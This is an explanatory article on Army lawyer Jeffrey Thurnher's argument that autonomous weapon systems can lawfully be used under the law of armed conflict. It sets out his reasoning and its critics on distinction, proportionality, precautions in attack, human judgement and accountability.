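# Jeffrey S. Thurnher on the legality of autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict

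## Who is Jeffrey Thurnher, and what did he first argue?

Jeffrey S. Thurnher is a lawyer in the United States Army who has written on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. In articles and book chapters from 2012 to 2018, he argued that armed forces could lawfully use such weapons in many circumstances under the existing law of war. He first made this argument in *No One at the Controls*, an article for American commanders.

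*COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*, an undated biography on West Point's Articles of War website, outlines Thurnher's career. He comes from Woodbridge, Virginia, and spent four years as a military intelligence officer in Germany and Kosovo. After law school at the College of William and Mary, he served as a military lawyer, including with a brigade in Afghanistan and as a NATO legal adviser in Germany. In 2009 he won the Military Prize of the Lieber Society, the group within the American Society of International Law that studies the law of war. By 2012 he was a major in the Judge Advocate General's Corps, the Army's legal branch, and taught international law at the US Naval War College. He was a lieutenant colonel by May 2013. In 2018, when he published his last known work on the legality of autonomous weapons, he belonged to the International and Operational Law Department of the Army's Office of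 the Judge Advocate General.

The West Point biography lists Thurnher as a colonel and the Staff Judge Advocate (chief legal adviser) of the 82d Airborne Division. Grantham (2025), an Army photographer, recorded him in the same role at US Army Reserve Command on 9 April 2025 in *USARC SJA Addresses Workshop Attendees*. This is the latest post that public sources confirm. From 2013 on, his publications on autonomous weapons state that the views are his own, not the US government's.

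### The law and the classes of weapon

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the treaty and customary law that governs the conduct of war. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) describe it as a balance that states have struck between military necessity (their interest in winning) and humanity (their interest in limiting the harm). Treaties bind the states that join them, but customary law binds every state because states follow its rules out of a sense of legal duty.

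The difference between treaty and customary law matters to an American lawyer because most of the rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the United States is not a party to it. In *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Thurnher (2013) treats the rules he relies on as customary law too, so that they bind the United States anyway. He acknowledges in a note that this is somewhat uncertain. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a large study of customary rules in 2005, and the US government did not accept its findings on certain provisions, though in practice it treats many of the Protocol's rules as legal obligations.

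Two bodies of law apply to any weapon. Weapons law covers whether the weapon is unlawful in itself, however it is used. A warhead filled with glass fails this test because the fragments needlessly complicate medical treatment. Targeting law covers whether a particular use of a lawful weapon is lawful. A soldier may fire a weapon only if it passes both tests, but an unlawful use on one battlefield does not make the weapon illegal on every battlefield.

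The Pentagon sorts weapons by how much they do without a person. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human chooses the target or the category of target. For example, a pilot picks a target, and a "fire and forget" missile locks on and attacks it without further help. A human-supervised weapon, such as the Patriot system that shoots down incoming missiles, selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon does this without needing anyone to watch. Schmitt and Thurnher knew of none in American service in 2013. As something close, they cited the armed ground robots that South Korea had begun developing to patrol the demilitarized zone on its northern border. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the popular names for the three classes: human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

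According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the only substantive difference between the last two is that one has a person watching who can override the weapon. They add that even a fully autonomous weapon involves humans, since someone has to program its limits and someone has to decide to send it into a particular battle. Much of Thurnher's legal argument depends on what those two people do.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), such weapons were still not in widespread development in March 2026, and US policy did not prohibit them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says that people routinely confuse the classes and that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning.

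### The military case in "No One at the Controls"

Thurnher wrote *No One at the Controls* (2012) for operational commanders, the officers who plan and run military campaigns. The article appeared in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal, in the fourth quarter of 2012, before Human Rights Watch called for a ban and the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy, both in November of that year. He therefore answers critics who wrote books and law-journal articles, as there was no campaign against the weapons yet. He calls the weapons "lethal autonomous robots", a term that covers machines on land, in the air, and on or under the sea.

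Thurnher thought autonomous weapons were coming soon. The American fleet of unmanned aircraft had grown from fewer than 50 in 2000 to over 7,000 in 2010. IBM's Watson computer had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, and Google's driverless cars had covered about 140,000 miles of Californian road with only sporadic human help. The machine learning in both impressed Thurnher. It let them find patterns in data and improve from mistakes, and he expected future weapons to use it in deciding whether and how to attack. These examples are indirect evidence about targeting, because an enemy has every reason to disguise itself and nobody on the Californian roads was trying to do that. The Pentagon now requires tests against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, according to the Congressional Research Service.

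Thurnher argues that keeping a human in the loop will put a military at too great a disadvantage, for three reasons. First, operating one remotely controlled aircraft takes scores of people, including pilots, technicians and intelligence analysts, and he expected budgets and the uniformed force to shrink. Second, combat may become too fast for human controllers to direct their machines in time, so a force without autonomous weapons could not compete with an enemy that had them. He names China among the countries developing systems with autonomous features. Third, a remotely controlled weapon depends on its communications link, so an adversary who jams the satellite signal or breaks into the network can keep it from finishing its mission. The third reason has held up best, since the Congressional Research Service still expects autonomous weapons to be used where communications are poor or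 unavailable.

In 2012 the United States kept a human in the loop for lethal decisions. Thurnher attributes this largely to legal uncertainty, which he tries to resolve in the rest of the article.

### Four principles

He tests the weapons against four principles of the law of armed conflict: military necessity, distinction, proportionality and the ban on unnecessary suffering. He concludes that they would "arguably" comply with all four in the "vast majority of circumstances". His reasoning differs a good deal from one principle to the next.

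Thurnher says that military necessity confines attacks to military objectives, which are things whose nature, location, use or purpose makes them worth attacking for a definite military advantage. Compliance depends mostly on the commander. Headquarters would give the robot a mission and a list of targets or types of target, and the robot would comply by following its orders as long as everything on the list is a valid military objective. Targets that are not on a list are harder. If the robot goes to the aid of friendly troops under attack, self-defence makes necessity easy to show, but Thurnher suggests that commanders may still want to keep robots out of such emergencies.

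Distinction is the duty to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. Thurnher expects image recognition to tell them apart consistently when the enemy is an army in uniform. But many enemies wear no uniform, and the law protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Thurnher concedes that robots, like people, would find it hard to judge when that is happening. He adds, drawing on the roboticist Ronald Arkin, that a robot has the advantage of having no life to protect. A commander can therefore order it to hold its fire until someone shoots at it, or even sacrifice it to make a hidden combatant reveal himself. This lets a robot wait for better evidence, but it still has to work out who in a crowded street fired the shot.

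Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Lawyers judge the decision to attack by what the commander could expect beforehand, not by its results, and ask whether a reasonable commander could have made it. Thurnher is least confident about this rule. Humans have always made this judgement, and he writes that it "remains unclear" whether a robot's decision about what is excessive could meet a standard based on a reasonable person.

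Thurnher therefore looks for ways around the problem. A commander could use the robots where the law tolerates more civilian harm, against high-value targets or a declared enemy force in a high-intensity war. Or the commander could set a ceiling on expected civilian casualties for the mission, and the robot would have to ask a human before exceeding it. With a ceiling, a person makes the hardest part of the decision in advance. But the ceiling limits only civilian harm and doesn't account for the target's military value. A number of deaths that is acceptable for destroying a headquarters may be excessive for destroying a single truck, so a ceiling is safe only if the commander knows fairly well in advance what the robot will encounter.

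Thurnher sees little conflict between autonomous weapons and the principle of unnecessary suffering, which bans weapons and ammunition calculated to cause needless injury. His examples of banned items are hollow-point bullets and glass-filled warheads. A robot firing standard American munitions would cause the same kinds of injuries as a soldier firing them.

### Objections and replies

Thurnher then takes up four objections, which he calls strong. One is that nobody could be held accountable for a robot's unlawful killing. He replies that the state would be accountable.

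Another objection is that the law of armed conflict assumes a human makes the decision to kill, so a weapon that removes the human falls outside it. Thurnher answers that this law is flexible. It adapted to submarines, helicopters and nuclear weapons, and he does not think autonomy is a drastic enough change to justify throwing out the existing rules. He has a point about the rules surviving, but his examples do not quite meet the objection, which is about who decides, because a person decided when to fire each of those weapons. He also observes that states have often outlawed a weapon and then accepted it once it spread. That is a fair prediction of how states behave, but it leaves open what the law required of them before they accepted the weapon.

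A weaker objection compares autonomous weapons to lasers designed to blind soldiers, which states banned. Some critics argue from that ban that a weapon can be possible to build and still too abhorrent to use. Thurnher replies that blinding lasers are objectionable because of the injury they cause, whereas the new feature of an autonomous robot is how it is controlled. The robot would use conventional munitions and be about as lethal as a manned system. This seems right as an answer about unnecessary suffering. It doesn't answer people who find it abhorrent for a machine to decide on a death at all, but they object to the loss of the human decision, which is the previous objection.

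The remaining critics say that proportionality requires a "holistic" judgement, one that considers the whole situation, and that comparing probable casualties with a limit is not enough. Thurnher answers that the commander's orders on acceptable harm may already contain that judgement. He also argues that the law doesn't require a holistic judgement, only a balance between military advantage and expected harm. The first answer is stronger, and it relies on a person making the judgement. The second is a reasonable reading of the rule's text, but it doesn't settle his own doubt about whether a machine can strike that balance as a reasonable commander would.

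### Advice to commanders

Thurnher calls these questions "complicated and unresolved", so he recommends controls beyond what he thinks the law requires. He says commanders should build the rules of engagement, tactical directives and any national restrictions into the robot's algorithms, and update the algorithms quickly when those rules change. Robots that cannot be updated in the field must, in his view, be easy to recall and reprogram. He expects the most difficulty with underwater vehicles, which may be out of contact with headquarters for long periods.

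He would also limit where the robots fight, ideally to places with few civilians, such as under the sea or in the Korean demilitarized zone. Elsewhere, a target of particularly high value might justify their use.

The type of conflict matters as much. Robots suit high-intensity wars with status-based rules of engagement, which let troops attack any member of a declared hostile force. They are poorly suited to counterinsurgency, where the authority to use lethal force usually depends on whether a particular person has shown hostile intent or committed a hostile act. In such fights, and in emergencies where the target is not on any list, he thinks it may be best to send manned systems instead.

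Finally, every robot should have a human override that lets a commander shut it down or recall it immediately. It should also have preset triggers, such as expected civilian harm above the limit, that require it to ask permission before attacking. The person who answers must clearly understand the robot's situation and must not approve requests automatically.

These last controls are hard to reconcile with the military case for the robots, because an override and a request for permission both need a communications link. Thurnher's closing argument for the robots is that they can strike after an enemy has cut the link and at a pace no human can match. A robot that has lost contact could wait, which would give up much of the advantage he claims for it, or it could continue without the override. He does not say which he would choose.

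Thurnher finds autonomous weapons lawful in "most circumstances", but he advises commanders not to use them in counterinsurgency, the kind of war the United States had been fighting for a decade in Iraq and Afghanistan. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a cautious commander may decline to use a weapon the law allows. But Thurnher's reasons for caution are legal, chiefly the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters, so "most circumstances" makes best sense as a claim about open war between organised forces. The threats he has in mind at the end, Chinese jamming and cyber-attack and swarms of Iranian patrol boats, belong to that kind of war. On that basis, he urges the United States to commit itself fully to autonomous targeting.

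His later writings on the subject include:

- January 2013: *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a short guide for the American Society of International Law. Thurnher replaces the four principles with the division between weapons law and targeting law, and gives full treatment to precautions in attack, the duty to do what is feasible to verify targets and reduce civilian harm.
- May 2013: *Out of the Loop*, with Michael Schmitt, who then chaired his department at the Naval War College. Schmitt and Thurnher reject a general ban while accepting that the law might already prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons.
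- June 2013: Reeves and Thurnher (2013), in *Are We Reaching a Tipping Point?*, call a ban premature and warn that pressure from campaigners could tip the law's balance too far from military necessity.
- 2018: *Feasible Precautions in Attack and Autonomous Weapons*, a book chapter in which Thurnher concludes that the use of these weapons will probably be lawful "under many circumstances", a more modest phrase than the "vast majority" of 2012.

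## Can an attack by an autonomous weapon be lawful?

Thurnher says an attack by an autonomous weapon can be lawful, on conditions that grow stricter the closer civilians are to the target. In his January 2013 guide, he considers weapons law first and targeting law second. He and Schmitt worked out the details four months later.

### The weapon itself

The ban on unnecessary suffering, the older of the two main rules of weapons law, goes back to a Hague treaty of 1899, and Article 35(2) of Additional Protocol I restates it. Schmitt and Thurnher agree with Thurnher's 2012 article that autonomy alone cannot breach the ban, but the munition can. If a state armed an autonomous aircraft with bombs whose fragments doctors would struggle to find in a wound, the combination of aircraft and bomb would be unlawful.

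The other rule bans indiscriminate weapons. Under Article 51(4)(b), a weapon is unlawful if nobody can aim it at a specific military target. Thurnher argues that an autonomous system passes this test if a force can supply it with data reliable and accurate enough to direct it at such a target. Article 51(4)(c) covers weapons that hit their target but have effects nobody can control, such as a disease that spreads from soldiers to everyone else. Schmitt and Thurnher give another example, an autonomous cyber weapon that attacks networks shared by soldiers and civilians with malware likely to spread through the civilian side. The malware would make the weapon unlawful in itself if it caused injury or physical damage.

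Human Rights Watch objected in its November 2012 report that fully autonomous weapons could not sense or interpret the difference between soldiers and civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher reply with the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The Scud was too inaccurate to hit a military target in a city reliably, so firing it at cities was unlawful. But Iraq could lawfully have fired it at troops in open desert, and Scuds did strike some very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. The Scud was therefore a lawful weapon that Iraq used unlawfully. By the same reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian at all is lawful in itself if it has a use where there are no civilians, such as an attack on a tank formation in a remote desert.

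They add the condition that the weapon must be capable of discriminate use *given its intended use*. An anti-personnel system designed for cities, where fighters and civilians mix, has to be able to tell them apart. If it can't, it is unlawful in itself, even though someone could in principle use it in a desert. A system designed for the desert has to be kept there by limiting its range and endurance or programming a boundary into it. It arguably needs a time limit too, since few places are always empty of civilians.

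The condition makes the first step stricter than the Scud comparison suggests. It also lets a crude system pass if the state plausibly says the system is for use in the desert, and legality then depends entirely on the second step. The standard can also change. Schmitt and Thurnher note that many of the bombs dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today, because more accurate weapons now exist. As sensors improve, autonomous weapons that cannot identify civilians could eventually count as indiscriminate too.

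Wood (2025) defends much the same position in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that distinction regulates the uses of weapons and that the conditions of use matter more than the technology. Wood is responding in part to opponents who think autonomous weapons are too unpredictable ever to be discriminate. The Scud comparison only partly answers that worry. A commander can draw a circle around the places where a Scud might land, but for a mobile system that finds its own targets, the circle must include everywhere the system can reach. Whether an attack is lawful therefore depends largely on the system's geographic boundary and time limit.

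### Distinction

Targeting law begins with distinction, and the legal test is whether the system can reasonably tell civilians from soldiers in the circumstances of the time. Here Thurnher turns his 2012 advice about where to use the weapons into a legal point. A fairly low ability to distinguish would satisfy the law in open war or in a remote place, but the demands are "drastically higher" in a city or a counterinsurgency, and he accepts that even the best sensors may not meet them.

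Schmitt and Thurnher give an intermediate case, a road that carries both military and civilian traffic. Using a system there that cannot tell the two apart would be unlawful. They also conclude that an attacker must use the sensors a weapon has. For example, if a system can tell military aircraft from airliners, sending it into shared airspace with the relevant sensors switched off would be an indiscriminate attack.

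They are confident in modern sensors, which can measure an object's shape, speed and material, identify its engine, intercept its signals and watch it for long periods before an attack. Markus Wagner, a law professor then at the University of Miami, partly agreed in *Autonomy in the Battlespace* (2012). He expected machines to match certain military objects against stored descriptions with the accuracy the law requires, but considered people a much harder problem.

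Wagner gives the example, adapted from two earlier writers, of a village where people carry the kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, for religious reasons. Soldiers looking for insurgents are about to enter a compound when some boys wearing the dagger chase a ball towards the gate. Their father runs after them, shouting in a language the soldiers don't understand. A person could be expected to see children playing and a frightened parent, where a machine might register several armed people approaching fast. Wagner concludes that distinction requires qualitative judgement, which measurement cannot replace.

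Schmitt and Thurnher reply that an autonomous weapon must not be held to a higher legal standard than one operated by humans, and that humans make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Pilots also routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, where they cannot read the intentions of the people aboard.

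The two disasters show that having a human in the loop does not guarantee a correct decision. But both involved aircraft, and instruments are good at measuring things like altitude, so the disasters provide little evidence about Wagner's village. Even on the *Vincennes*, a correct altitude reading would not have been enough to identify an airliner.

Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, argue that the debate lacks a systematic comparison of soldiers and machines. They have plenty of evidence about soldiers. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. Heat, fatigue and stress impair soldiers' judgement, and experiments have found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. In one of their test cases, which resembles Wagner's, women cut grass with metal sickles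 in an area where the enemy has attacked before. The attacker has to recognise civilian clothes, see that the women are not digging a fighting position, and tell a sickle from a rifle. Trabucco and Heller suspect that machines will eventually do better in some such situations, but say that nobody can know without the research.

Combat use has not settled the question either. In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. Heller (2023) reported that forces had used weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. But Trabucco and Heller say it is unclear whether the Russian Lancet and Ukrainian Punisher drones ever attacked fully autonomously, because a human normally supervises them. Heller describes the Lancet as engaging a preselected target, which sounds closer to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class.

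Human Rights Watch also raised the case of a machine that keeps attacking someone who has stopped fighting, and called this a breach of military necessity. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that necessity underlies the whole law of armed conflict and is not a separate rule. This is a change from Thurnher's 2012 article, which tested autonomous weapons against necessity. They add that the law already forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are otherwise out of the fight. The machine therefore still has to recognise a surrender, even if attacking someone who has surrendered breaks a different rule from the one Human Rights Watch named.

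### Proportionality

For Thurnher, proportionality involves two tasks of very different difficulty: estimating the civilian harm and judging the military advantage.

Estimating the harm to civilians is easier than weighing the military advantage. The US military uses a procedure called the collateral damage estimation methodology, which accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher have no doubt that a machine could run such a calculation, though it would still depend on good information about who is in the buildings. In American practice, the result determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, not whether the attack is proportionate. That officer then weighs the military advantage.

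The military advantage of an attack depends on the situation. An attack that destroys a command post and kills five civilians yields more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. Destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops yields more than destroying one far from the front. Schmitt and Thurnher think machines are unlikely to make robust assessments of this kind on their own any time soon.

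They therefore develop the limit on civilian harm from Thurnher's 2012 article. Each type of target would have its own limit, which a person would already have judged to generally satisfy the proportionality rule. They suggest that one civilian for an enemy tank "would generally be reasonable" in a high-intensity war. The limit could be adjustable. It might rise when the system finds a concentration of tanks, since each tank in the group poses a greater threat than it would alone, or when a tank is heading towards the front. Late in a war, the destruction of a tank might justify no civilian deaths, and a commander could not then use a system with a fixed limit of one.

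The table shows how such a system would behave. Only the limit of one comes from Schmitt and Thurnher, and the limits of two and zero are illustrations.

| Situation | Limit for each tank | Expects no civilian deaths | Expects one | Expects two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tank, high-intensity war | 1 | Attacks | Attacks | Holds fire |
| Tank in a large concentration | 2 | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
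| Single tank, enemy close to defeat | 0 | Attacks | Holds fire | Holds fire |

"Attacks" here means only that the limit does not stop the system. The target must still be lawful, and the duty to take precautions still applies.

Human Rights Watch argued that no one could program a robot to "duplicate the psychological processes in human judgment" that proportionality requires. Wagner writes that the civilian harm and military advantage being compared both keep changing, and that there is no formula for how many civilians a tank is worth. Reasonable people also disagree about whether an attack is proportionate. Wagner describes a general who watched two hours of video of a compound and ordered its destruction although civilians were there. The general reasoned that insurgents were openly carrying weapons in and out, and that the civilians should have taken this as a warning. Wagner finds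 that reasoning debatable at the very least, and asks whose judgement the programmers should copy. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons could be lawful only against remote targets with little chance of civilian involvement, which would make them useless for most operations.

Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the number set for acceptable civilian harm need only be reasonable, not exact, because the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgment". A soldier surprised in combat cannot consider every variable either. This answers the demand for a precise formula, but it leaves open whether a number chosen before a battle is still reasonable during it.

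A fixed limit on the civilian harm a weapon may cause when destroying a tank is safe if it is low enough to be lawful in every situation the weapon might meet. Setting the limit too low means the force forgoes some lawful attacks, which is a military loss but not a legal wrong. If the weapon might meet a tank of no military value, such as one whose crew has abandoned it for good, the law would tolerate no civilian harm, so the limit must be zero. A limit of one is therefore defensible only when the commander can rule out such cases, which is easier for an hour-long mission over a known battlefield than for a week-long patrol. By 2014 Thurnher was writing that values set in advance would have to be extremely conservative.

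Even a cautious limit leaves questions open. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a building beside the tank holds ten people, all of whom would die in an attack. The average expected harm is one death, so a system that compares averages with its limit would attack, though a commander might well hesitate. A limit for each tank also doesn't cap the total deaths in a mission. Attacks on ten tanks could kill ten civilians without the system ever exceeding its limit, even if the tenth tank hardly mattered.

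Adjustable limits help with some of this. Thurnher suggests that operators could keep updating a target's value on a sliding scale and restrict the area and duration of the attack. But updates need the communications link that he expects an enemy to cut, and if the system adjusts the limit itself, it takes over part of the assessment that Schmitt and Thurnher doubt machines can soon make. Training a system to learn proportionality from examples is also difficult. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who observes that such legal terms may be vague by design, whereas a learning system needs precise labels. A preset number avoids this problem because a person supplies the value, but that person must be able to defend it.

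Forces have rarely had to rely on such numbers. According to Sari (2026), they have so far used autonomous systems mainly against things that are military by nature, such as missiles and military aircraft, and in places with few civilians. The expected harm there is usually close to zero, so the limit seldom affects whether an attack goes ahead. Sari expects advances in machine learning and sensors to spread autonomous targeting to more kinds of target and environment. People's lives would then depend on the number in settings where the case for a fixed one is weakest.

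### Precautions in attack

An attack on a lawful target can be proportionate and still be unlawful because the attacker failed to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account.

One precaution is to verify the target. Schmitt and Thurnher say a force must first send a drone to narrow down where the enemy is if it can do so and this would make the autonomous weapon less likely to mistake civilians for soldiers. The force need not send the drone if the risk to it outweighs the gain in identification, or if the drone would be more useful elsewhere. Another precaution is to choose between possible targets. An autonomous weapon may not attack electrical substations if attacking the transmission lines is feasible, would disrupt enemy command just as well, and would endanger fewer civilians.

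Schmitt and Thurnher call the choice of weapon the key to the whole controversy. If an autonomous weapon is likely to cause more civilian harm than a human-controlled one, the force must use the human-controlled one, unless that would lower the chance of success or put the operator at significant risk. The exception for operator risk could cover many cases, since sparing operators is one of the main attractions of autonomy, but it doesn't cover remotely controlled drones, whose operators are already out of danger. When a drone with a working link is available, the autonomous weapon therefore has to be at least as safe for civilians or more likely to succeed. If the enemy jams the link, the drone is no longer an available alternative.

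By 2014 Thurnher had added the converse point that the law may require the use of an autonomous weapon where this is feasible and would protect civilians better. This follows from the same rule, which favours the available weapon that does the least harm for the same military result. The rule covers only the weapons a force has at hand, so it does not require states to buy autonomous ones.

Jonathan Herbach drew the opposite conclusion from the duty of precaution. In a 2012 article that Schmitt and Thurnher quote, he argued that armies should not field autonomous combat robots because nobody could judge how likely they were to avoid civilian harm when deciding which precautions were feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher call this view curious and say they disagree with him on the facts and the law, but they don't answer him in detail. Herbach has a point, since a commander cannot compare weapons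 without some idea of how much harm each will do. But this is an argument against using untested systems, and it weakens as test results become available.

Thurnher returned to precautions in a chapter on wars between states, published in *Dehumanization of Warfare* (2018). The book's contents show that he takes five duties in turn: verifying the target, suspending or cancelling an attack, giving effective warning, choosing between targets, and choosing weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. In 2013 he and Schmitt had treated Article 57, the source of these duties, as customary law. In the 2018 chapter he notes that the United States disputes the customary status of one provision, apparently the duty to choose the less harmful of several targets. If the American view is right, that duty does not bind the United States, the country he was advising, and a protection he and Schmitt had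 relied on is weaker in its case.

An attacker must suspend or cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This duty is especially difficult to meet with an autonomous weapon, because when the weapon is out of contact, only its own sensors can detect a change. If a family arrives beside a targeted tank after launch, the system has to detect them and include them in its estimate of civilian harm.

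Jensen finds no insurmountable legal obstacle in any of these duties. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not that a human perform it, and he thinks future weapons may perform it as well as people or better. Thurnher also concludes that an attack by an autonomous weapon can be lawful, but he is more guarded and calls the questions about precautions "valid concerns".

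## Who makes the judgements, and who is responsible for them?

Targeting law requires judgements that nobody can reduce to measurement, and Thurnher doubts that machines will make them in the foreseeable future. His legal case rests on the claim that people will still make these judgements, but earlier than they do now.

Schmitt and Thurnher find that the rules on attacks repeatedly require judgements about what a target is worth, when civilian harm becomes excessive, whether another check on the target is feasible, and how much doubt is too much. Some scholars had concluded that a weapon unable to make these judgements could not comply with the law. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that a person makes them beforehand, and that the weapon only compares what its sensors detect with preset limits.

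By 2014 Thurnher was less sure that existing law settles the matter. He listed subjectivity and responsibility as areas where the law might have gaps and might need further development once forces fielded the weapons.

### When people decide

Human judgement first enters when someone programs the weapon. The programmer turns a qualitative judgement into a number the software can use, such as the limit on civilian deaths for each tank attacked. If the settings are fixed, the programmer chooses them during development, possibly years before the war. If they are adjustable, an operator can set them just before launch or remotely during the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher compare the settings to rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire. They expect forces to make the settings stricter than the law requires, if only because no human is in the loop.

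In their view, the decisive moment is when the commander orders the weapon into battle. The commander must know the weapon's range, its blast radius and the values others have built into it, and must judge whether those values suit this battle. If the settings are fixed, the commander can only accept the engineers' judgement or not use the weapon. Even a diligent officer may find this hard because, while a limit on civilian deaths is easy to inspect, software that has learned from examples may contain no readable setting that shows its worst weakness.

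Thurnher argues that the longer the gap between the last human input and the strike, the more the battlefield may have changed, and the less reasonable the decision to deploy generally becomes. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a weapon whose settings rely on a study of "pattern of life", the habits of people in the target area. If those habits change, the settings are out of date. An operator who is still in contact with the weapon may be able to correct them, but without contact, no one can correct them after launch.

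Time matters mainly as a measure of how much conditions may have changed. In 2013 American researchers were designing an anti-submarine vessel to stay at sea for up to 90 days, at first with a human approving any attack. Less might change unexpectedly in 90 days in an empty ocean than in one hour in a city whose residents are fleeing. Thurnher sets no maximum, and a single figure for all weapons would make little sense. Without one, though, commanders following his rule would know to favour shorter periods but not how long is too long.

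### Doubt about the target

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. As Schmitt and Thurnher read the rule, an attacker need not be certain but must hold fire when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same circumstances hesitate. Those circumstances include the value of the target, the danger to friendly troops and the chance of another opportunity to attack.

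A machine would have to express this doubt as a number, using software that estimates from sensor data how likely a person is to be a lawful target. A small body would lower the estimate because it suggests a child, while firing a weapon would raise it. Someone would set the threshold below which the machine must hold fire, and could set it lower on an active battlefield than in a quiet district. Schmitt and Thurnher think such algorithms are possible in theory but very hard to develop.

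Suppose the software correctly flags 99 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians. If half the people present are fighters, about 98 per cent of those it flags are fighters. If only one person in a hundred is a fighter, the figure drops to one in three, because there are far more civilians to flag wrongly, even though the sensors perform equally well in both places. The machine's estimate of whether a flagged person is a fighter therefore depends on somebody's prior estimate of who is in the area, which may go out of date after launch.

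Thurnher's 2012 proposal that a robot wait until someone shoots at it would reduce the doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher add a version for computer networks, in which a system warns an intruder and strikes back only if the intrusion continues. Waiting works against an enemy who is about to attack, but not against the driver of an ammunition truck, who has no reason to shoot. It also gives up some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Schmitt and Thurnher acknowledge that other unmanned systems have no need to protect themselves either. A remotely controlled vehicle can also wait to be shot at because nobody is on board, so this advantage does not require removing the human decision.

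In 2016 Thurnher named doubt and subjectivity as the two aspects of targeting that autonomy affects most. He called the concerns legitimate but still expected many uses of autonomous weapons to be lawful. He limited that analysis to wars between states, so it doesn't cover insurgencies.

### Must someone decide near the moment of impact?

In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, objects that Schmitt and Thurnher admit the human input may come long before the killing but do not address the consequences. She argues that if someone programs a computer to kill months or years before an operation, most people would agree that no human is meaningfully involved in the killing. She concludes that a human must make the ultimate decision "at or very near the time of the lethal impact".

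O'Connell's objection is partly moral. Even a soldier with a legal right to kill has to exercise conscience, and she doubts that anyone can program conscience or common sense. Heller replies that such critics imagine a human who perceives accurately, reasons well and is immune to negative emotions, and that psychological research has shown no such person exists. This is a strong reply to the claim that people decide better. But O'Connell would not let even a computer that could replicate human conscience make the decision to kill, because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

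She and Thurnher are also partly answering different questions. He describes the law as it stands. She grants that existing law supports her rule only by inference and analogy, calls the rule new, and wants a treaty to establish it. The rule would affect existing weapons. Nobody can abort an intercontinental ballistic missile after launch, though it takes many minutes to hit its target, and she suggests that states might have to refit such missiles. She would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome.

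Forces have long accepted a delay between the human decision and the deaths, as the missile example shows, and this seems to help Thurnher. But a ballistic missile flies to a place that a person chose, while the commander of an autonomous weapon approves an area and a description of targets before anyone has picked out the people or vehicles it will hit. O'Connell's worry about time is most convincing here, because the particular target is chosen during the delay.

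### Thurnher's three answers on accountability

In 2012 Thurnher wrote that the law of armed conflict does not require a human to be personally accountable for battlefield mistakes or violations. The state would be responsible, as it would if a sophisticated mine exploded incorrectly and injured a civilian, though people may feel a "visceral" need to find someone to blame.

Thurnher is right about accidents, and some campaigners have conceded much of the legal point. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control demanded that at least one human be personally responsible for certain decisions in war. In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the group calls this a new principle and says it never claimed to prove the principle from existing law. But Thurnher's statement does not hold for the gravest violations. As Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains, the Fourth Geneva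 Convention and Additional Protocol I oblige states to prosecute war crimes such as wilfully targeting civilians. A state cannot meet that duty just by accepting responsibility itself.

In May 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that humans "will always be accountable" for the use of autonomous weapons. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where both are present commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Commanders are responsible if they ordered the crime, if they knew or should have known of it and did nothing to stop it, or if they learned of it later and took no action against the offenders. Designers are responsible only if they specifically designed the system to commit a war crime.

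In 2014 Thurnher added a reasonableness test that covers the decision to deploy the weapon in the circumstances and the expected time between launch and strike.

These answers are consistent only if "always accountable" means only that people must always answer for their decision to use the weapon. If that decision was reasonable, no person is to blame for what followed, and only the state is responsible, as Thurnher said in 2012. If the phrase means that a person is guilty of every unlawful killing, it contradicts his earlier article.

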